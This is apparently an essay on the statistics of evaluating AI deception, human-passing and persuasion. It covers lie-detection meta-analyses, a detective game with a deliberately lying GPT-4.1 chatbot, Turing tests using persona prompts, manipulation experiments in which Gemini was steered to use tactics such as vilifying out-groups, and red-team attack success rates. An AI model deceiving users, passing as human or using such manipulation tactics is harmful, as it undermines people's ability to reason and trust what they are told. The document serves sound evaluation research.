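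In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, about how much individuals differ. It covered 247 samples, with 12,704 raters and 6,060 senders, and examined four quantities. A rater's ability is the percentage of statements they judge correctly, and a rater's credulity is the percentage they judge true. A sender's detectability is the percentage of raters who judge that sender correctly, and a sender's credibility is the percentage who believe the sender. Raters barely differed in ability but differed more in credulity. The largest differences were in senders' credibility.

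Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, tried to find conditions under which ability would vary more. They played 12 recordings of German speakers to Australian students who didn't understand German, reasoning that some people might be better at reading voices and faces when the words gave no information. They also tested German speakers on 18 recordings. The table gives the reliability of each quantity as coefficient alpha, which measures how consistent a person's score is across statements or raters. (It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.)

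| Quantity | 2008 meta-analysis | Australian students | German speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater ability | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Rater credulity | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sender detectability | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Sender credibility | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A second estimate in the meta-analysis, the Spearman–Brown coefficient, was 0.22 for ability, 0.75 for credulity, 0.70 for detectability and 0.81 for credibility.

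The replication exaggerates the contrast between raters and senders because each sender's score is an average over more than 100 raters, while each rater's score is an average over only 12 or 18 statements. The reliability of a single judgment, calculated by reversing the Spearman–Brown formula, is about 0.11 for sender detectability among the Australians and 0.22 among the Germans, compared with 0.014 and 0.002 for rater ability. The difference is still large, but less extreme than the one between the averaged scores' reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. The replication also failed to measure credulity reliably, probably because it had too few statements.

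A larger dataset shows more clearly that raters differ in credulity. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reanalyzed a study in which 50 people each answered eight questions, with instructions to lie on four, and then judged one another's answers, for a total of 19,348 judgments. Raters' accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With about 390 judgments per rater, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so any real differences in ability were small. The share of answers that raters believed averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, far more than chance would produce.

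Raters may differ more in ability on other tasks. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly reliable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a transgression, but not when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. So although raters are about equally good at detecting adults' lies, an evaluator can't assume they are equally good at detecting an AI system's lies.

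### Deceptive senders or deceptive statements

The 2008 meta-analysis appeared to show that some people are much better liars than others. But if each sender makes only one statement, a study can't separate differences between senders from differences between statements. Suppose two people seem so honest that 70% of raters believe whatever they say. If one lies and the other tells the truth, raters will be right 30% of the time about the first and 70% about the second, so the liar will look 40 percentage points harder to judge. If each had told one lie and one truth, raters would have been right 50% of the time about both.

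Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, used several statements from each sender and more than 45,000 judgments to estimate the effects of rater, sender and statement together. They found no support for the claim that accuracy depends on the sender. Differences between statements explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, mostly because truths were easier to recognize than lies (16.8%). Differences between raters explained less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy, but 12% of the variance in whether they answered "lie" or "truth" and 46% of the variance in their confidence.

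These results agree with the earlier work on raters but not on senders. Senders still mattered in one respect, because the same sender's lies and truths could differ in how easy they were to detect. A person with an honest manner is easy to judge when truthful and hard to judge when lying, and the two effects cancel in an overall average.

Levine and colleagues found that senders' detectability had a standard deviation of 8 points, even though most senders had told as many lies as truths. But each sender's average came from only eight answers. If some answers were easier to judge than others, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, the averages would vary this much without any lasting difference between senders.

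### Testing how well a system lies

An AI system corresponds to a sender, and its outputs to the sender's statements. Systems may differ more than people do, but an evaluation with few outputs can't establish that. If the share of raters who catch a lie has a standard deviation of 20 points from one lie to the next, a test with ten lies per system has a standard error of 6.3 points from the choice of lies alone. Having more raters judge the same ten lies would not reduce that error, but using 100 lies would reduce it to 2 points.

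In simulations based on their data, Levine and colleagues found that results became more stable as the total number of judgments grew. They argue that researchers worry too much about the number of raters and too little about the number of senders. This advice suits measures of accuracy, which hardly varies between raters. It suits the share of lies believed less well, because raters varied in credulity about as much as senders varied in credibility. With five raters from that study, the share of statements believed would have a standard error of about 4 points, however many statements they judged.

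Each system should also produce truthful outputs, preferably in answer to the same questions, and the evaluator should verify that they are true. A model that makes an honest mistake when instructed to be truthful would otherwise add a falsehood to the truths. With both kinds of output, the evaluator can fit a single model to every judgment:

z(P) = −c + d′X + (r₀ + r₁X) + (s₀ + s₁X) + o

P is the probability that the rater answers "lie", and X is +½ for a lie and −½ for a truth. The term r₀ is the rater's suspicion, and r₁ is the amount by which the rater's sensitivity exceeds the average. The term s₀ is how dishonest the system sounds in general, and s₁ is how much easier than average it is to tell its lies from its truths. The term o is the effect of the particular output. To test whether two systems differ, the analyst would also let raters' responses vary by system, treating raters as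 a random factor.

*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) explains how to fit models of this kind, with terms for raters and senders. The main alternative, calculating d′ separately for each rater, fails when a rater catches every lie, because z(1) is infinite. Pooling everyone's answers avoids this problem but underestimates sensitivity. For example, the trusting and suspicious raters in the first table have pooled rates of 67% and 33%, which give a d′ of only 0.88. The mixed model instead uses information from other raters in its estimates for raters with few or extreme answers.

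Measuring an individual rater's credulity takes more statements than most studies use. The spread in the data of Levine and colleagues implies that a reliability of 0.75 would take about 90 statements per rater. An evaluator who only wants to compare systems can skip this measurement by having the same people judge all the systems.

Raters may also be less credulous in a test than in ordinary use, because participants in a lie-detection study expect lies. If a rater with a d′ of 1 has a criterion of 0 in the laboratory but 1 at home, the rater catches 69% of lies in the laboratory and 31% at home. A published d′ is therefore a better guide to another setting than a published share fooled, although familiarity with the system could also change d′.

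### People questioning a deceptive chatbot

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) used a detective game at an Italian science festival to test how well people could detect a lying language model. Players questioned two chatbots about a crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to be truthful and allowed the other to deceive. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

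Players identified the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. If the games are independent, the 95% interval is about 52% to 61%. Because players had to accuse exactly one chatbot, a general distrust of machines couldn't raise or lower the score. Choosing between two sources is easier than judging one, since the player can compare them. The share correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, so 56.6% corresponds to a d′ of 0.24, close to the 0.20 implied by the 2006 meta-analysis of people judging people.

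The answers contained more information than players used. The deceptive chatbot asked the player an average of 0.36 questions per answer, compared with 0.12 for the truthful one, and it hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6%. A simple statistical classifier based on such features identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from labeled answers in other games, while players received no examples before they started. The comparison therefore leaves open whether people could learn to notice the same signs.

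Players' own tactics didn't help much. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest, though a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in 17. Asking about specific facts of the case was no more successful, possibly because both chatbots had that information.

The study can't separate raters from systems or outputs, and its score doesn't quite measure lie detection. The deceptive chatbot was free to tell the truth, so a player could lose without hearing a lie. The truthful one sometimes had a reason to be evasive, as in a case where it had suffered an embarrassing shutdown. Accuracy ranged from 59.9% in the email case to 46.7% in one where the chatbot also had to impersonate a superhero, but three cases are too few to show which kinds of lies are hard to detect. The data also count games rather than people, and the same person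 could play more than once.

### The three-party Turing test

In a Turing test, a machine deceives by passing as a person. If an interrogator talks to one partner and then answers "human" or "machine", the interrogator's trust directly affects the result. Someone who can't tell the two apart but answers "human" 70% of the time will pass 70% of machines. A more suspicious interrogator who also can't tell them apart might pass only 30%. The pass rate for machines therefore means little unless it is compared with the pass rate for real people.

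Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen avoided this problem in an experiment released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI system, and after five minutes judged which one was the person. The researchers randomly assigned 126 students and 158 people recruited online to be interrogators or human witnesses. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also reports the results of a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations.

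Some of the models received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet slang. The last column converts each result into the interrogators' sensitivity with the same formula as for the detective game:

| AI witness | Minutes | Chosen as the human | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 | 56% | −0.21 |
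| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 5 | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 21% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% | −0.32 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 | 56% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 1.35 |

Interrogators would choose a perfect imitation of a person as the human 50% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means they could distinguish it from real people but mistook the differences for signs of a human. According to Dolan, those signs were small typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal directness. A model whose instructions favor them can display them more consistently than a real person does. The result therefore depends on interrogators' expectations and could reverse if people learned to suspect witnesses who show these signs.

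LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from 50%, but guessing by careless interrogators could have hidden a real difference by pulling every score toward 50%. ELIZA's 23% limits how much guessing there could have been. If attentive interrogators always recognized ELIZA, 46% of the choices were guesses, and attentive interrogators chose LLaMa about 61% of the time. GPT-4.5's 73% would have been even higher without guessing.

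The forced choice removes the effect of an interrogator's general suspicion, just as a pairwise preference removes the effect of a rater's severity. It doesn't remove differences in skill, a habit of choosing the witness on one side, or personal ideas of how people write. It also makes the score depend on the human witnesses. If they are bored and reply in single words, the AI system will win more often without being any better. The students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, which the human witness would know about.

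GPT-5's lower score doesn't show that it imitates people less well than GPT-4.5, because the replication used longer conversations and different participants. LLaMa, the anchor, was tested in both experiments and scored 56% each time. This suggests that the changes made little difference for LLaMa, but one anchor can't show whether they would have affected GPT-4.5.

### Telling GPT-5's answers from people's

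In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people fail to distinguish AI text from human text because the two are too similar or because people overlook the differences. They used short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking. Participants read two correct answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model that had not been told to imitate people. The researchers asked some participants which answer was the AI's and others which was the human's. Nearly 2,000 people judged each model's answers, making one judgment each.

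| Who judged, and whose answers | d′ when asked for the AI's answer | d′ when asked for the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones, but less well than GPT-4's. Their sensitivity was 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, which corresponds to choosing correctly about 55% and 65% of the time. These values aren't directly comparable with the d′ values given above for the detective game and the Turing test, because Zhao and colleagues subtracted z(F) from z(H) without correcting for the advantage of seeing both answers side by side. Dividing by √2 makes this correction and gives 0.19 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for GPT-4.

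The criterion, c, also has a different meaning in this study. A hit is choosing the first answer when it is right, and a false alarm is choosing it when the second is right. c therefore measures a preference for the first or second position, not whether people tend to trust machines. People showed no reliable position preference with GPT-4's answers, but GPT-4 strongly favored the first answer when the researchers used it as a judge.

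A statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4's. People still relied heavily on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's longer answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. Dense punctuation and the absence of typing errors were better clues that an answer came from GPT-5. GPT-5 used these clues when judging, but its 1,920 judgments are repeated answers from one rater, so they don't show how well AI judges do in general.

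Zhao and colleagues collected only one judgment per person, so they could compare groups but couldn't estimate how much individuals differ in sensitivity. People who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked which answer came from the AI. Frequent users were no better when asked which came from the human, so the evidence that experience helps is mixed. If experience does help, an evaluator needs to decide whether the target population is today's average adult or people who use the system every day.

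People did much better when asked which of two answers was the AI's than when asked which was the human's, even though answering one question also answers the other. In their three-party Turing test, Jones and Bergen asked interrogators which witness was human. The interrogators might have identified more of the AI witnesses if they had been asked which one was the machine.

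## Persuasion experiments

A persuasion experiment measures whether participants believe or do something different after reading the system's messages or talking to it. Participants don't judge the system, as they would in a lie-detection study or a Turing test. Researchers can't tell from final answers alone what participants already believed or how easily they change their minds.

### Sounding persuasive and changing minds

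It is easier to ask people how persuasive a message was than to measure whether it persuaded them. But their answers are ratings, so they also reflect each rater's severity, taste and halo effect. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants talked with models that took either an affirmative or a critical position. They rated the model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but the measured changes in their opinions differed substantially from these ratings. Someone who already agrees with a message may find it convincing but has the least room to move toward it.

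Ratings and measured changes can also agree. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), a chatbot urged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In some conditions, a second chatbot played a fellow listener who was skeptical at first and then gave in. This raised both the persuasiveness ratings and the change in participants' attitudes. An evaluator therefore can't know beforehand whether ratings can adequately replace measuring change.

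Changing people's attitudes doesn't necessarily change their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behavior. Prompting models to give a lot of information was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in one of the studies it was the least effective way to change behavior, such as signing a petition.

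### Change that the system didn't cause

Suppose participants rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their support again. The average rises from 40 to 50. Some or all of that rise could have happened without the chatbot.

Participants' starting points limit how far they can move. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, so a study of opponents will usually find larger changes than a study of the general public. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students questions with right answers and then had a language model argue for one of the answers. In one experiment, confidence in the model's answer rose by 53 points among participants who had disagreed with it and fell by 8 points among those who had agreed.

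Part of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked the questions on which each participant was most confident. Survey answers contain some chance variation, so an unusually high or low answer tends to be followed by a more typical one. If people's first and second answers have the same average μ, the same spread and a correlation of ρ, someone who first answered x is expected to change by

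(1 − ρ)(μ − x)

With a ρ of 0.8 and a μ of 50, people recruited because they answered 20 will average 26 the second time, even if nothing happened in between. An evaluator without a comparison group could mistake that six-point rise for persuasion.

Participants may also want to please the experimenter. Someone who answers a question, hears arguments for one side and then sees the question again can guess what result the experimenter wants. This demand effect shifts answers in the direction the system argued, so it looks like persuasion. It should have less influence on choices that cost participants money.

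When a question has two possible answers, unsure participants may switch between them by chance. Jones and colleagues assume that a participant with confidence c, from 0 to 1, does so with probability (1 − c)/2. Subtracting this chance rate brings the results of two of their experiments much closer together. An assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded 61% of participants in the first experiment and 21% in the second. Participants in the first were unsure of their answers, so about 40% would have switched by chance, compared with 2.8% in the second. The excess over chance was therefore 21 points in the first and 18 in the second. A group that answered twice without advice would have provided a direct measurement of the chance rate. The true rate may be lower than the formula gives, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

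### Before-and-after measures, random assignment and a control arm

Let b be a participant's first answer, d the change that would appear on a second asking without the system, and τ the system's effect on that participant. The second answer is then b + d + τ. Regression to the mean and the effects of further thought belong in d. Each addition to the design removes part of this sum:

| Design | What the result contains |
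|---|---|
| One group, asked afterwards only | b + d + τ |
| One group, asked before and after | d + τ |
| Random assignment to the system or a control arm, asked afterwards only | τ, plus chance differences between the arms in b and d |
| Random assignment to the system or a control arm, asked before and after | τ, plus chance differences in d |

The before-and-after measure subtracts the starting belief. The control arm provides an estimate of d, and random assignment makes that estimate fair by giving both arms, on average, the same mix of stubborn and impressionable people. Without random assignment, people who chose to talk to the chatbot might already have been more open to changing their minds than people who declined.

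With random assignment, the before measure is no longer needed to avoid bias, but it can make the result more precise. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 30 and each arm has 200 people. The standard error of the system's effect depends on the correlation between first and second answers:

| Analysis | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare second answers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
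| Compare changes | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Compare second answers, adjusting for the first in a regression | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Subtracting a weakly related first answer adds more noise than it removes, so the regression is the safer choice. Asking beforehand can also alert participants to the purpose of the study or make them want to appear consistent.

The control arm also determines which effect the experiment measures. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each read five paragraphs, one of them off-topic, and gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after each one. The off-topic paragraph shows how much opinions shift when people are asked again. It doesn't control for the demand effect, because it gives readers no hint about which way to move their answers. A control text that argues for the same side as the system gives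 the same hint, but the comparison then shows only how much more persuasive the system is than that text.

Random assignment can isolate one feature of a message in the same way. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) assigned people to read AI-written policy messages that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people shown a label believed it.

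### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting information.

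Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, it was their support for one of three national proposals. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

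- explicit steering, where the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- non-explicit steering, where the model had the goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent facts;
- a control arm, where participants turned over information cards that also favored one side.

Conversations lasted at least five turns. Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions about acting on it, one involving their own bonus payment.

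The study's measure of belief change depended on where a participant started. People who started on the side the model or cards supported, or exactly at 50, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. A person at 48 can therefore flip by moving a few points, while a person at 5 has to move more than 45. This makes the control arm essential, because it shows how many people cross these thresholds without the AI.

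The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts. The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome under explicit steering divided by the odds with cards, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, explicit steering against cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
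| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Finance: asked for an advisor | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
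| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health: asked for an advisor | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

In policy and finance, the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer. The effects on behavior were weaker. Of the six behavioral outcomes, only petition signing and investing the bonus differed significantly between the AI and the cards.

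Google DeepMind's Helen King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the AI was least effective on health topics. That is true relative to the cards, but explicit steering flipped a larger share of opposing beliefs in health (55%) than in policy (49%). The odds ratio is lower in health because the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, flipped 46% on their own. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger health cards may explain part of the difference between domains.

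The behavioral outcomes are also harder to interpret than the beliefs. In finance, participants could invest their bonus in any strategy, including one the model had argued against. The increase from 52% to 62% could therefore partly reflect people who felt more confident after a discussion, whichever strategy they preferred.

A language model used for labeling identified manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the tested model's replies about policy under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions had nearly the same effect on participants. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while vilifying an out-group and casting doubt on participants' sources of information were associated with more. These tactics were not randomly assigned, however. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because a participant was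 resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective even if it worked.

### Whether the AI's effect differed between countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on manipulation from one region may not generalize to others. They compared the frequency of four outcomes in each domain across the three countries and found differences in all 12 tests. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 paired comparisons. The United Kingdom and the United States did not differ significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons in the appendix, although the main text gives the figure as 9 of 14.

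These tests pool the conditions, so they include people who saw only the cards. A difference between countries could mean that the AI is more persuasive in one of them, or that people there sign petitions and donate more readily whatever they have read. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit money in the policy and health experiments, though they strengthened their beliefs less often. If they were more willing to donate in every condition, that would produce this result even if the AI's effect were the same in every country.

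Suppose 20% of people in one country act after seeing the cards and 30% after talking to the AI. In another country, the figures are 50% and 60%. With equal numbers of people in each condition, the pooled rates are 25% and 55%, and a test like the study's would find a large difference between the countries, even though the AI adds ten percentage points in both.

To find out whether its effect differs, an analyst needs a condition-by-country test, such as the test of β₃ in

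ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C + β₃AC

Here P is the probability of acting, A is 1 for the AI and 0 for the cards, and C is 1 for the second country and 0 for the first. The coefficient β₂ is the difference between countries among people who saw the cards. The coefficient β₃ is the difference between countries in the AI's effect, and it corresponds to a rater-by-system interaction, with countries in place of raters.

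Whether the AI's effect differs between the two countries depends on the scale. In the example, the AI raises the rate by 10 percentage points in both countries, but the odds ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.20/0.80) = 1.71 in the first and (0.60/0.40)/(0.50/0.50) = 1.5 in the second. To reach an odds ratio of 1.71 in the second country, the AI would have to raise the rate from 50% to 63%. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the data. Percentage points are more useful for working out how many additional people will act.

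The study's appendix lists all 24 of its tests of independence. Twelve compare conditions with the countries combined, and twelve compare countries with the conditions combined. None tests whether the differences between conditions vary by country, and the published odds ratios also combine the countries. The study therefore shows that outcomes differ between countries, but it doesn't show that the AI's effect differs between them.

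Such a test would have had limited power even in a study of this size. Each combination of country and condition in the policy experiments had about 400 people. For petition signing, a comparison of explicit steering with the cards would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries' effects only if that difference were about 13 points or more, while the average effect was 6.7 points.

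The materials also varied by country. Indian participants considered Indian funds and Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with a cash payment. Their bonus in the policy experiment was ₹180, compared with $3 or £3 elsewhere. Even a significant condition-by-country result could therefore come from differences in the topics or stakes rather than in the people.

### Assistants that are always wrong

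Jones and colleagues examined how much people rely on an assistant that has misled them before. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, which argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

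| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Correct answers revealed | Persuaded by an always-right model | Persuaded by an always-wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants relied less on a bad advisor only if someone told them it had been wrong. Without that feedback, an always-wrong model was about as persuasive as an always-right one. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of the first two experiments, which took place at different times.

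The first three experiments also included a questionnaire that measures susceptibility to persuasion. Across all three, participants who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded (p = 0.005). Most of the association came from questions about whether people enjoy effortful thinking, and those who did were harder to persuade. Participants who considered themselves experts in the subject were no harder to persuade than the rest.

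A slope of 3.9 points is small compared with the effect of prior confidence. Among participants whose first answer was correct, the estimated chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at a confidence of 50% to 60% at a confidence of 90%. With random assignment and 100 people per arm, the arms would typically differ in average susceptibility by 0.14 standard deviations, which would shift the result by about half a point. If an evaluator instead tested one system on a group a full standard deviation more susceptible, the shift would be 3.9 points.

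People may nevertheless differ more in susceptibility than this slope implies. Questionnaires measure a trait with error, which weakens its measured association with other variables. Participants filled in this questionnaire after the conversations, so people who had just changed several answers may have described themselves as easier to persuade because of it. An evaluator who wants to use susceptibility as a predictor should measure it before the conversations.

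### Political conversations with and without steering

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots change people's political opinions without being told to. They recruited 1,523 American adults, who each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. A program assigned each participant to one of six conditions separately for each topic. In four of them, the participant talked with a model whose earlier answers on that topic leaned conservative or liberal, and the model either was or was not instructed to argue that side. In the fifth, a model presented both sides, and in the sixth there was no conversation.

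Participants stated their position only once, after any conversation, so the study relies on random assignment to balance their prior beliefs. Because each person gave up to four answers, the analysis included a separate intercept for each participant. The intercept accounts for a person's general leaning toward one side, but not for how easily that person is persuaded, which would require a random slope. Four answers per person are too few to estimate such slopes well.

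Uninstructed models had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 0.98 and a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Models instructed to argue their side moved answers about 10.6 percentage points further toward that side than uninstructed models did. The average effect across instructed and uninstructed models was 3.5 points. That average reflects the study's mix of conditions more than the effect of any one chatbot, because the researchers deliberately assigned more conversations to uninstructed models.

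The balanced conversation had about the same effect as no conversation, so talking to a model about politics doesn't by itself push people one way. This comparison doesn't rule out a demand effect in the steered conversations, because a balanced model gives participants no hint about which answer is wanted.

In 391 cases, participants assigned to a conversation let the timer run out without writing anything. The main analysis kept them in their assigned condition, a practice called intention-to-treat. Dropping them raised the average odds ratio from 1.48 to 1.58, but those who wrote nothing may differ from the rest, and the control group has no matching participants to drop.

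Trust in language models, familiarity with them, interest in politics and two similar characteristics made no reliable difference to how much participants changed their views. Participants changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so they say it needs to be replicated.

### Effect sizes on different scales

The average effect in the political experiment can be written as an odds ratio of 1.48 or as 3.5 percentage points. The odds ratio sounds much larger, since it would normally mean a rise from 50% to about 60%. The figures differ partly because the odds ratio compares people who met a conservative model with people who met a liberal one, so it covers movement in both directions, while the 3.5 points appear to describe movement in one. Odds ratios from a statistical model with a separate intercept for each person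 also tend to be larger than those for the population as a whole, because they describe the change in one person's odds.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies in which people and language models tried to persuade 17,422 participants. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average outcomes divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so models and people were about equally persuasive on average. Because the models were compared with human persuaders rather than with no message, a g near zero doesn't mean that they had no effect.

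Dividing by the standard deviation makes results on different questionnaires comparable, but it also makes the effect size depend on how much participants' views vary. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 5 points in both a like-minded group with a standard deviation of 20 and a divided group with a standard deviation of 35. Then g is 0.25 in the like-minded group and 0.14 in the divided one.

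The 12 estimates behind the average of 0.02 also varied considerably, and about 76% of the variance between them reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Two of the estimates were based on ratings of how effective a message seemed, one on compliance in a quiz, and most of the others on attitudes. The type of model, the subject and whether the exchange was interactive together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that this analysis may be overfitted, since it fitted six coefficients to 12 data points. The newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

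A comparison between AI and human persuaders also depends on who the humans are. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded participants in 83% of conversations and human advisors did so in 65%. The human advisors were ordinary online participants, and in about half of their conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Experts arguing for what they believe might have done better.

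### Whose susceptibility the effect describes

Suppose a chatbot moves people who are unsure about a policy by 20 points and people with firm views by 5. A randomized experiment in which half the participants are unsure will correctly estimate an average effect of 12.5 points among its participants. If only a fifth of voters are unsure, the average effect among voters is 8 points.

Reweighting the results to match the voters would recover the 8 points only if the evaluator had recorded how sure each participant was. The mix of participants also matters when comparing systems. Two chatbots in one randomized experiment are tested on the same mix on average, so any difference between their effects reflects how well each persuades that mix. If two separate studies report effects of 4 and 8 points, the second chatbot may be more persuasive, or its participants may have been less sure of their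 views. Random assignment balances participants' dispositions between the arms of each study, but the measured effect is still specific to the population they came from.

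## Red teaming

The usual score in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in drawing harmful output from a system. It reflects both the attacker's skill and the rater's standard for success, and the attacker and rater are often the same person.

### Two people in one success rate

For a single attempt, the additive model becomes

y = μ + s + a + (a × s) + r + e

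The system effect s is high for a system that is easy to attack successfully. The attacker effect a reflects the attacker's skill and persistence, and (a × s) is how much better or worse an attacker does against one particular system than expected from a and s alone. The rater effect r is positive for a rater who readily calls an output harmful. A statistical model would express these terms in log-odds, but percentages are easier to follow.

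Suppose a skilled attacker succeeds in 60% of attempts and everyone else in 20%, whichever system they attack. The skilled attacker makes most of the attempts on A and few of those on B:

| Attacker | Attempts on A | Successes on A | Attempts on B | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Others | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Everyone | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

System A seems almost twice as easy to break as the other system, with attacks succeeding 52% of the time compared with 28%, although the two are equally safe. Comparing each attacker's success rates on the two systems would show this.

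Persistence also affects the results if the evaluator counts completed tasks instead of attempts. With a 2% chance of success per try, someone who tries 10 times completes the task 18% of the time, and someone who tries 50 times completes it 64% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison of two automated methods for this reason. The success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 chances at each request and the second had one.

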